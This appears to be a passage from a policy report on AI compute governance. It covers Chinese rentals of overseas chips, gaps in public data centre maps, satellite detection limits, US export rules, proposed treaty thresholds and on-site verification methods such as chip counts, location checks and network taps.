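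3. Subtract the chips that the leading American AI companies use, which leaves about 11 million.
4. Allow for smaller owners that don't rent out their chips, which leaves about 9 million.

The lower limit is the sum of the rentals by Chinese companies that journalists and others have reported. Chinese companies could reach the upper limit of 9 million only if they rented every available chip, leaving none for the clouds' other customers. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate, though a total of reported deals will be too low if others have stayed secret. ChinaTalk's April estimate of about 1 million is also near the bottom of King's range.

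In November ChinaTalk estimated that China was renting about 1.2 million H100e of chips useful for training advanced models, but called its numbers "illustrative, not gospel". Its estimate of the rented share of China's computing had fallen from over a third to about a fifth because its new model gave a much larger total, not because China rented less. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the total, China can use about 6 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's April total.

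A few tenants make a large difference to these estimates. By ChinaTalk's count, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, which runs two of them, gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. That is a good guess, but the 69% covers all of DayOne's revenue, so it doesn't show what share of the chips at either site ByteDance uses.

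Finished AI models can also offer clues about which chips were used to make them. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of being made using Blackwell chips. If so, the companies must have rented or smuggled the chips. The signs don't show which they did, or where the chips were.

### Rules that ask about the tenant

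A new American rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, or a group of linked ones, that gives a Chinese company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number.

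- One H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units
- 12 million ÷ 15,832 = about 760 H100s

That is about 300 B200s, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. They would need roughly 0.6 MW of IT power. Satellites can reliably detect data centres only from about 10 MW, so officials can't enforce the limit with satellite imagery.

Checks on who uses the chips will depend on paperwork. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The answers will go to suppliers and officials, and the public may see few of them. The rule applies to any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so registering a Malaysian entity should no longer help a company avoid it. Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90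 days, or until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

ChinaTalk reports that a Chinese company's rented chips need no licence if it uses them only for commercial recommender systems. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose main product relies on recommending videos. But outside measurements of heat or power could not show whether a chip was ranking videos or training a language model.

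Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia verbally told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The report doesn't specify whether the 51% refers to chips, hours or revenue, and only the cloud companies have the records to calculate any of these.

Even with good evidence about power, most claims about use are inferred or asserted. At Abilene, facility power is corroborated, and in spring 2026 images and a statement from Oracle both indicated that two buildings were running. But no public meter reading shows how heavily the chips there are used, and the evidence that OpenAI uses them comes from companies with a stake in the project. At Horinger, outsiders have inferred from fans and vapour that three buildings are running, and Huawei's customers there are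 unknown.

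## How much AI computing capacity is missing from public maps?

Abilene and Horinger are two of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's public directory. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 the directory covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The other 54% is known only from chip sales. The 90% interval for coverage is 30% to 79%, so the missing share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

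### How coverage has grown

An earlier dataset relied mainly on what owners chose to announce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) listed about 500 systems and estimated that they made up 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. It included any system with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one. The leader that March was Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed only about 2,000 similar chips to qualify. Despite this low threshold, the dataset missed most of the world's capacity, partly because some of the largest owners disclose little. Google, for example, hardly publicises where it installs its TPUs.

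Epoch AI's directory launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites. It covered about the same share with far fewer entries because Epoch had started with the biggest sites.

| Date | Share of world capacity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10–20% | About 500 systems listed by Pilz and colleagues |
| November 2025 | About 15% | Epoch AI: 13 sites, 2.5 of roughly 15 million H100e |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% | Epoch AI: 5.2 of 20.2 million H100e |
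| September 2026 | 44% | Epoch AI: 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% | Epoch AI: 96 sites |

The share of capacity on the map has tripled in about a year, but the amount missing has also grown, from about 12.5 million H100e in November 2025 to 15 million in March 2026. If sales kept growing as they did in the year to mid-2026, and chips take three months to install, about 36 million H100e were in service in early December 2026. The 54% missing from the map would be about 19 million H100e, nearly as much as chipmakers had sold in total by the end of 2025.

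Epoch AI's directory also has to keep growing to cover the same share of the world's capacity. At the same growth rate, the world total rose by over a fifth between mid-September and early December, so the directory's total had to rise by the same proportion to stay at 44%. New entries tend to add less than the early ones did. The directory's five largest sites have about 4.4 GW of IT power between them, or 29% of its total.

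Coverage figures go out of date quickly. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten wrote that Epoch had identified the sites of 15% of 20.2 million chips, but the 15% was from November 2025 and the world total was from a later date. Epoch's own figure for that later total was 26%, so Koopmanschap and Barten considerably understated the map's coverage.

### Why the interval is so wide

The calculation is a single division:

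- Coverage = capacity in service at known sites ÷ capacity in service worldwide

On 31 March 2026, known sites held 26% of the world's AI computing capacity, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100 equivalents. Both totals are estimates. The world total comes from Epoch's chip sales data, which are based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The total for known sites is estimated mostly from cooling equipment and assumed chip types.

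The estimated share of chips at known sites depends heavily on the delay between selling a chip and switching it on. The 20.2 million used for the end of March is about what chipmakers had sold by the end of December, so Epoch seems to allow one quarter. Sales have recently added about 27% to the world total each quarter. If the true delay were two quarters, fewer chips would be in service and the known sites would hold about 58% of them. With no delay, they would hold about 36%. The assumed delay could therefore account for much of the interval.

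Errors at the known sites don't all cancel out, because many of them are shared. Suppose, as an illustration, that the total for known sites and the world total each had an independent error of a factor of 1.4. The combined factor would be:

- exp(√(ln² 1.4 + ln² 1.4)) = about 1.6

Dividing and multiplying 46% by 1.6 gives a range of 29% to 74%, close to Epoch's published range. Better satellite images would only partly narrow this range, because they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in the world total.

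Smaller errors in the sales data also affect how complete the map looks. Epoch's data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei but not from China's other chipmakers, which makes the map look more complete than it is. Judging by ChinaTalk's figures, those companies had made up to about 200,000 H100e by the end of 2025, or about 1% of the world total. Broken chips and chips in warehouses count as sold, so they make the map look less complete.

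### Where the missing capacity is

If the unmapped chips need as much power per H100e as the mapped ones, they need about 17.7 GW of IT power. That could mean about 113 more sites of the directory's average size (157 MW), or about 350 sites of 50 MW. The actual mix of site sizes is unknown.

**China** has the most obvious gap. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites then in the directory were Chinese. It attributes the low count to what open sources can verify, not to where companies are building. Two of the Chinese sites are Huawei's campus at Horinger, with 81,000 H100e, and Alibaba's at Zhangbei. The data Globaia reproduces list about 213,000 Nvidia H20s at Zhangbei, equivalent to only about 32,000 H100e. Together the two sites hold about 5% of the 2.2 million H100e implied by China's official total for mid-2026.

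The announcement-based dataset did better here, with China accounting for about 15% of the computing performance it covered. Pilz and colleagues suspected that Chinese owners had become more secretive, but did not think this had affected their coverage.

China's total computing capacity is itself hard to determine. The research firm IDC had expected it to reach 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025 (Tao, 2025, *China's AI compute centers*), but the official figure was 1,590.

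China can't account for most of the missing capacity. Epoch estimates that only about 10% of the computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up there, so even a complete map of China would raise coverage by less than ten percentage points. The United States received about 72%. Even if all the mapped capacity, 46% of the world total, were American, the map would still leave out American capacity equal to 26% of the world total, or nearly half of what is missing. Some of the mapped sites are outside the United States, so the American gap must be larger, unless one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

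**Sites under 100 MW** probably hold much of the missing capacity. Epoch works mostly from the largest sites down, though it sets a lower threshold outside the United States, and it acknowledges that many smaller sites could add up to a significant amount of computing. Even these sites can be large, since 100 MW can power about 50,000 recent chips. The directory does include some much smaller sites, such as one in Globaia's copy of the data that has a single building with about 17 MW and 11,470 H100e.

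Researchers can catalogue smaller sites if they make the effort. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a database of known and announced European AI data centres of 10 MW or more, and projects that they will total around 2 GW by the end of 2026. Even if none were in Epoch's directory, adding them all would fill only about a ninth of the 17.7 GW gap.

**Older buildings** are mostly missing because Epoch concentrates on data centres that opened in 2024 or later. Chips sold before then add little to today's computing capacity, but owners may have put newer chips into those buildings.

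**Missing permits** make sites harder to find and plans harder to follow. Without a document that gives the address, Epoch may have to search images of a whole county, as it did in Mississippi. Missing documents are an even bigger problem before construction begins, because there is nothing to photograph.

A building without visible cooling, such as one of Amazon's standard design, may be on the map even though its power is poorly known. Some of the error in the 46% therefore comes from sites that Epoch has already found.

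### Uncatalogued or hidden?

A site can be missing from a map even if nobody hid it. Epoch AI learns of most sites from announcements, news, social media and other databases. For example, it first heard of Crusoe's Goodnight data centre in Texas from Aterio, a data company. If nobody mentions a site, Epoch may never look for it, even if it is visible on Google Earth and the county has extensive records on it.

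China officially counts 42 clusters with at least 10,000 AI chips each, many times the number of Chinese sites in the directory, which suggests that the directory may be missing many of them. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip that Epoch assumes for Horinger, a cluster of 10,000 Ascend chips would need about 15 MW. A site that size should be large enough to spot from a satellite, but outsiders haven't matched most of the 42 clusters to buildings.

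The growth of Epoch's directory also suggests that much of the missing capacity has simply not been catalogued. The directory grew from 13 sites to 96 in 13 months, mainly because Epoch looked at more places. Some of the added capacity was new, but there is no sign that owners had become more open.

It is harder to estimate how much capacity could be hidden on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million H100e that Epoch had not attributed to a named company. They think analysts could trace many of these to their owners, leaving about a million, which they take as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

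The bound is weaker than it looks because it assumes that any hidden cluster would consist of chips without a known owner. A company or state with a known stock of chips could also keep some at a site unknown to outsiders. Epoch could name the owner of 78% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, but even now it can locate only 46%. The bound also covers only the stock at the end of 2025, which has since roughly doubled.

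### The evidence for a 10 MW floor

The usual floor for reliable detection by satellite, 10 MW or about 10,000 H100e, comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites behind it. If there were ten, the program could be missing as many as a quarter of large sites and still have a 5% chance of a perfect score. If there were 50, it could be missing about 6% of large sites and have the same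 chance.

The sample also contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so a real floor of 4 MW would have given the same results. The 10 MW figure is partly a convenient round number.

Koopmanschap and Barten say that the figure rests on a single analysis, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public research.

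Recognising a data centre in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, an analyst would have to check 10,000 false alarms, perhaps to find a handful of real sites.

### Why small sites look ordinary

Cooling equipment supports a floor of about 10 MW better than the classifier's results do, because the type of equipment changes at around that size. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites of three sizes with American commercial buildings.

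| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Cooling towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units on 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

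Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100e would fit in about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have a long row of towers. Large buildings of all kinds often have them, so the towers make a compact AI site easier to recognise than a huge one.

The cooling at a 1 MW data centre looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling is no different from ordinary air conditioning.

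The percentages alone don't support the distinction between 10 MW and 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten treat cooling towers on 3% of smaller buildings as rare, but central chillers on 3% of buildings as unremarkable. The amount of equipment relative to the size of the building distinguishes the larger site. That ratio changes gradually, so there is no sharp line at 10 MW.

The number of similar sites also grows quickly as the size falls. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The first range was a 70% interval and probably too low, because it missed many Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. Still, a team could plausibly check a thousand or so buildings one by one, while checking 30,000 would be a much larger job.

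Electricity records have a similar limit. A steady 10 MW load stands out to a utility, but aluminium smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines also have steady loads. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of over 10 GW, an average of about 75 MW each. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much power as a 0.1 MW data centre.

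Combining images with electricity records should find more sites than using either alone. But the two methods are likely to miss many of the same small sites, which have less visible cooling and less noticeable loads. Koopmanschap and Barten call the two independent, which is true of how analysts obtain them but probably not of which sites they miss.

All of this assumes that the operator isn't trying to hide the site; deliberate concealment raises the floor by an uncertain amount.

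### More computing beneath the same floor

Satellite images show a site's cooling, which depends on its power, so the detection floor is measured in megawatts. The amount of computing a site below that floor can hold depends on its chips. 10 MW supports about 4,800 H100e at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, but about 14,000 at the 0.7 kilowatts that Epoch estimates for the newest building at Google Omaha.

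The computing capacity that fits within a given power supply will keep rising. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance per watt of leading AI supercomputers grew 1.34-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every 2.4 years. At that rate, a 10 MW site that could hold 10,000 H100 equivalents today could hold about 18,000 in two years and 43,000 in five.

Epoch AI projects much steeper growth at the Omaha site, from 199,000 H100e on 237 MW to 904,000 H100e on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028.

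- Added computing: 904,000 − 199,000 = 705,000 H100e
- Added power: 395 − 237 = 158 MW
- Added computing per 10 MW: about 45,000 H100e

This assumes that Google keeps the chips already there. If it replaces some of them with newer ones, part of the gain comes from the existing buildings, and the figure for new equipment is lower. Either way, if the floor stays at 10 MW, a site just below it could have several times as much computing capacity within a few years as it would today.

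### The American threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency in charge of export controls, set a much lower threshold in its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate" total processing performance (TPP), according to a law firm's guide, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026). The number is in a new section of the regulations, 744.24, and the summary at the start of the rule refers only to "significant volumes of compute".

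TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number, so an H100 scores almost the same at 16 bits (990 trillion operations per second × 16 = 15,840) as at 8 bits, where it is twice as fast. This avoids the ambiguity over precision in China's official total. Export rules have mostly applied TPP to single chips. The main control on advanced chips starts at 4,800, with a lower limit for some other chips, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Aggregate TPP is the sum across many chips, and a total of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. TechCrunch estimates about 750, according to UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*.

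An earlier American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had a threshold of the same order. The government never enforced it, but it would have let a recipient import up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a simplified exception, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.

The old exception limited how many chips a company received. The new threshold counts the computing that a data centre supplies to companies from China and other restricted countries, whatever the size of the site. A foreign data centre with 127,000 H100e, the capacity of one building at Abilene, would reach the threshold by supplying 0.6% of that capacity to Chinese customers. A satellite could easily find such a building, but its images would not show how much of the capacity Chinese customers used.

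The count also covers "linked" data centres, which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites that operate as a single pooled resource. Analysts can't tell from outside whether two sites are linked.

Officials will need records that cover more than the direct customer. The rule applies even if the direct customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If a data centre later starts to supply a restricted company above the threshold, that counts as a new transfer and needs a licence. Katten advises operators to keep a running total of the computing they allocate to each group of customers, which would make the threshold easy to check. An operator without one might not know whether it had passed 12 million.

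The rule could produce other useful records. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient is American, in which case the exporter must report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates to the list, with an exception for approved companies. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the US or Malaysian government published even national totals, outsiders could check how much of the region's capacity appears on public maps.

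### Proposed treaty thresholds

Several proposed treaties set even lower limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits from four proposals, three of which restrict the speed or number of chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence above 10^17 operations per second and ban anything above 10^19. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher.

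The table converts these limits to a common scale and compares them with what satellites can reliably detect. The conversions use 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second and about 1 kilowatt per H100e, and count a rack as 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100e.

| Limit | H100e | Power | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (monitoring) | 16 | 0.016 MW | A tenth |
| 10^17 operations per second (licence) | 51 | 0.05 MW | A third |
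| 10^18 operations per second (licence) | 505 | 0.5 MW | 3 |
| 12 million TPP (US export licence) | 760 | 0.8 MW | 4 |
| 10^19 operations per second (ban) | 5,050 | 5 MW | 28 |
| *Satellite floor* | *10,000* | *10 MW* | *56* |
| 10^20 operations per second (ban) | 50,500 | 50 MW | 281 |

If the drafters meant 16-bit operations, the H100e and megawatt figures for the limits in operations per second would double. The 10^19 ban would then be right at the satellite floor, but the licensing and monitoring limits would still be far below it.

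Some of the proposals also limit the total number of operations in a training run, which outsiders can't see. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations, and Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10^25. A site with 10,000 H100e running at 40% of peak speed would exceed the first limit in a day and a half and the second in about two weeks. The same site would take four years to reach the 10^27 limit that Miotti and Aguirre both propose. An analyst who bought one image a month might well see the site but couldn't count its operations.

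Of the limits on speed, outsiders could check only the ban above 10^20 with reasonable confidence, and only for large violations. Estimates of a site's computing capacity can easily be wrong by a factor of two when the chips are unknown. A site that appeared to have 60,000 H100e might therefore be legal, but one that appeared to have 200,000 almost certainly would not be. The ban above 10^19 is borderline. Checking the export rule and the three lowest treaty limits would require customer records, chip tracking or inspections.

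Even the 10^20 ban may become harder to check. If chips keep improving at the rate that Pilz and colleagues found, the power needed to reach 10^20 will fall from 50 MW to 10 MW in about five and a half years. Based on Epoch's projection for Omaha, new equipment could reach that level with about 11 MW as early as 2028.

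## What would inspections and monitoring equipment add?

An inspector inside one of the buildings at Abilene could count its racks, of which there are about 700, and identify the type of chip in each. That would settle the two questions that are hardest to answer from outside, and the claim about chips would rest on inspection instead of assertion. But the operator would have to let the inspector in, which would reveal some information.

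The table compares seven forms of access. "Usable now" means that the technology is ready, not that any operator has agreed to it.

| Form of access | Claim it could settle | What the operator reveals | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory checked by serial number | The listed chips exist and are where the operator says | Number, type and location of chips | Usable now, given sales records to check against |
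| On-site count | The site holds so many chips of a given type | The hardware and the layout of the halls | Usable now |
| Cameras | Chips that inspectors counted have not left | Who comes in and what they handle | Usable now |
| Chip location check | A chip is in or near a permitted country | Rough location, sometimes more | Nvidia's software runs on over 100,000 GPUs |
| Power meters | How hard the equipment is working in total | Busy and idle periods | Ordinary meters exist, but secure ones need development |
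| Network taps | The data traffic fits the declared work | Times and sizes of messages, or their contents | Parts are on sale, but the whole system is untested |
| Re-running samples | The declared work happened as described | Models, data and code, unless a secure computer shields them | Needs years of development |

### Counting chips

States could begin physical inspections immediately, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that the chips stayed there. Most of the other methods the paper reviews need years of research first.

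A count gives only a total. Serial numbers identify each chip, so a verifier can compare the operator's list with the manufacturer's sales records. The verifier doesn't have to check every chip, either. Suppose that 1% of the 50,400 chips listed for a building were missing. A check of 300 serial numbers chosen at random would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time:

- 1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

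Finding a shortfall of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. That is still manageable, and the result would be far more precise than an outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two.

A count can show that chips are missing without showing what happened to them. Nvidia's checks on the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, for example, did not show where the missing 50,000 chips had gone.

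Baker and colleagues think a list of chips is much less sensitive than a record of what the chips do. A competitor could profit directly from a stolen model, but not from the address of a data centre. An enemy could use the addresses to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

For some owners, though, the number itself is a secret. An exact count at Horinger would help American officials estimate how many chips Huawei can make, which export controls are meant to limit.

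### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help to show where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

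- Maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × speed of light
- 0.01 seconds ÷ 2 × 300,000 km per second = 1,500 km

Johor, the Malaysian state where Chinese companies rent many chips, is nearly 2,000 km from the southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province. A chip that responded to a server in Johor within 10 milliseconds could not be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

A slow reply proves much less, because it might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a poor connection. Signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and network equipment adds more delay. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at finding a missing one. It also depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes as the main security problem.

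Researchers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia has also built a version into its own software, which combines the chip's signature with network delay to estimate only the chip's country, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Knowing the country is enough for many export rules, but not to work out a site's capacity or detect a foreign tenant.

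On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use this software, called Fleet Intelligence. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is less than 1.5% of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025. The requirement should raise the share, but Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

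The software collects the chips' locations, and Nvidia says it also shows how heavily a customer is using them, flags unusual power consumption or temperatures, and displays the results in a portal on Nvidia's own platform. An operator that installs it to prove where its chips are may therefore also give Nvidia a good view of how busy they are.

### Checking what the chips do

Power meters on individual racks would be less ambiguous than a single reading for a whole site. They would show which racks were busy, but not what the chips were calculating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classifying work by its power consumption would be difficult when the operator is a state with a reason to mislead.

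A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable without interrupting it, gives much richer evidence. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* distinguishes traffic between a data centre and the outside world from traffic among the machines inside. The external traffic includes users' questions, the model's answers and the instructions for training runs. The internal traffic is vastly larger and consists mostly of intermediate results passed between chips.

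The cost of the taps reflects that difference. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that taps on the outside links would cost under 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, and taps on the inside links roughly 0.2–1.5%. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a site with 100 MW of IT power costs about $3.8 billion, so the outside taps would cost under about $380,000 and the inside taps roughly $7.6–57 million.

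- Outside links: 0.01% × $3.8 billion = $380,000 at most
- Inside links: 0.2–1.5% × $3.8 billion = about $8–57 million

Even the higher figure is small compared with the price of the chips. But these figures are estimates rather than the actual costs of installed equipment. The inside estimate also assumes the taps record random samples of the traffic, because capturing all of it would be too demanding.

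Most of the parts for the monitoring equipment already exist. Manufacturers sell optical splitters in large numbers, and stock-trading networks, including the German stock exchange's, already use programmable taps. Hardware of this kind can process at least 800 gigabits a second. Short copper cables inside racks are much harder to tap than optical fibre, and Cankaya expects at least a year of work before anyone could start manufacturing equipment to tap them. In April 2026 Cankaya was still calling for pilots, starting with a demonstration limited to computing that answers users' questions.

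Re-running part of the declared work would test whether it is real. The operator declares a job with its model, data and code, and the verifier repeats a small part of it on a separate computer to see whether the results match. This could distinguish a training run from a day of answering questions, which no outside measurement of heat can do. Both sides would have to trust the separate computer with the operator's most valuable secrets, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says would be hard to achieve. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, since AI chips don't always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation.

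Meters and re-runs become more useful together. If a verifier knows how much computing the chips did in a month and how much the declared jobs needed, anything left over is unexplained. The accuracy this requires depends on the size of the site. One building at Abilene supplies about 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month:

- 50,400 chips × 720 hours = 36.3 million chip-hours
- 5% of 36.3 million = 1.8 million chip-hours, or about 2,500 chips running without a break

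Across all eight buildings, the same 5% error would be about 20,000 chips. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of advanced chips running for several months, so a 5% error at even one building could be as large as the activity they want to detect. That error is too large for this kind of accounting at the biggest sites, although it would be excellent for a satellite estimate of capacity.

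### Declared sites and undeclared ones

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into four tasks, two about what the operator has declared and two about what it may have left out.

1. Confirm that the operator did the work it declared.
2. Confirm that this work follows the rules.
3. Confirm that known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. Confirm that there are no unknown data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

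Re-running samples helps with the first task and provides material for the second. Taps and meters help with the third. All of these have to be in the building, so none can measure a building nobody knows about.

A verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 99% of violations at declared sites, but a search for undeclared sites would find only 20% of them. A government trying to cheat undetected would choose an undeclared site, and its chance of being caught would be 20%. Improving the inspections from 99% to 100% would not change that.

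Inspecting the declared sites would still be worthwhile, because it would rule out cheating there, which is cheaper than building a second data centre. A second data centre would need more chips, money, electricity and staff, each of which gives outsiders another chance to notice. Baker and colleagues also mention that several small violations could add up to a large one, even if each was below the limit for its own task.

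For the fourth task, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Few factories make AI chips, so a verifier could record each chip when it leaves the factory and then check that it stays at a monitored site. Any chip on the production list but at no declared site would be missing. The same subtraction shows that over half of the world's capacity is missing from Epoch AI's map, but that calculation relies on estimates, whereas the verifier would use serial numbers.

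Manufacturers' own records could be almost exact, whereas estimates based on revenue have errors much larger than 5%. If about 40 million H100e have left the factories, even a 5% error in the total is 2 million H100e, enough for 200 sites at the 10 MW size that satellites can reliably detect.

A new chip register would be incomplete from the start because many chips are already in unrecorded locations. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, enough for 66 sites of 10,000 H100e each. The gap would matter less as those chips aged and failed, but that would take years.

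Small sites matter more if several of them can work together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that the paper's conclusions will hold if it comes true. Inspectors then couldn't limit themselves to a few giant campuses.

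### Six layers

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer is meant to cover all four tasks, so that any one layer could verify an agreement and the others would provide backup.

1. **Security features in the chips** make each chip keep a trustworthy record of what it has run.
2. **Network taps** record the data that chips exchange.
3. **Sensors near the chips**, such as power meters, measure total activity, and re-running checks the declared part of it.
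4. **Whistleblower programmes** protect and reward staff who report violations.
5. **Interviews** give inspectors a chance to find inconsistencies in what staff tell them.
6. **National intelligence** uses informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

The first layer could give the clearest view of what chips do, but it poses the hardest security problems, and owners might have to replace existing chips. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some form of Confidential Computing, which lets an approved program work on encrypted data without showing the data to anyone. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools, the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues still expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

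Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. How well they would work is hard to predict, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

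Several layers should catch more violations than one. If three layers each missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, together they would miss one in eight. It seems fair to assume unrelated failures at declared sites, where a meter and an interview could fail for different reasons. The assumption is less convincing for undeclared sites, because the three equipment layers all depend on somebody knowing where the chips are. If a batch of chips is missing from the records, all three may miss it. The search for undeclared sites would then depend largely on people and intelligence, the layers whose effectiveness is hardest to measure.

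### Three inspections or seven

Better equipment doesn't remove the oldest objection to inspections, that they also give a rival information. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a scientific calculation.

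An invented example shows why science couldn't have settled the matter. If there had been 20 unexplained tremors in a year and one had been a test, inspecting three at random would have given a 15% chance of finding it, and inspecting seven a 35% chance. Inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. But neither government could have calculated whether 35% was enough, or whether four more visits were worth the extra risk of spying.

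The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could similarly cover the large data centres that satellites can see and leave out the smaller ones that would require visits.

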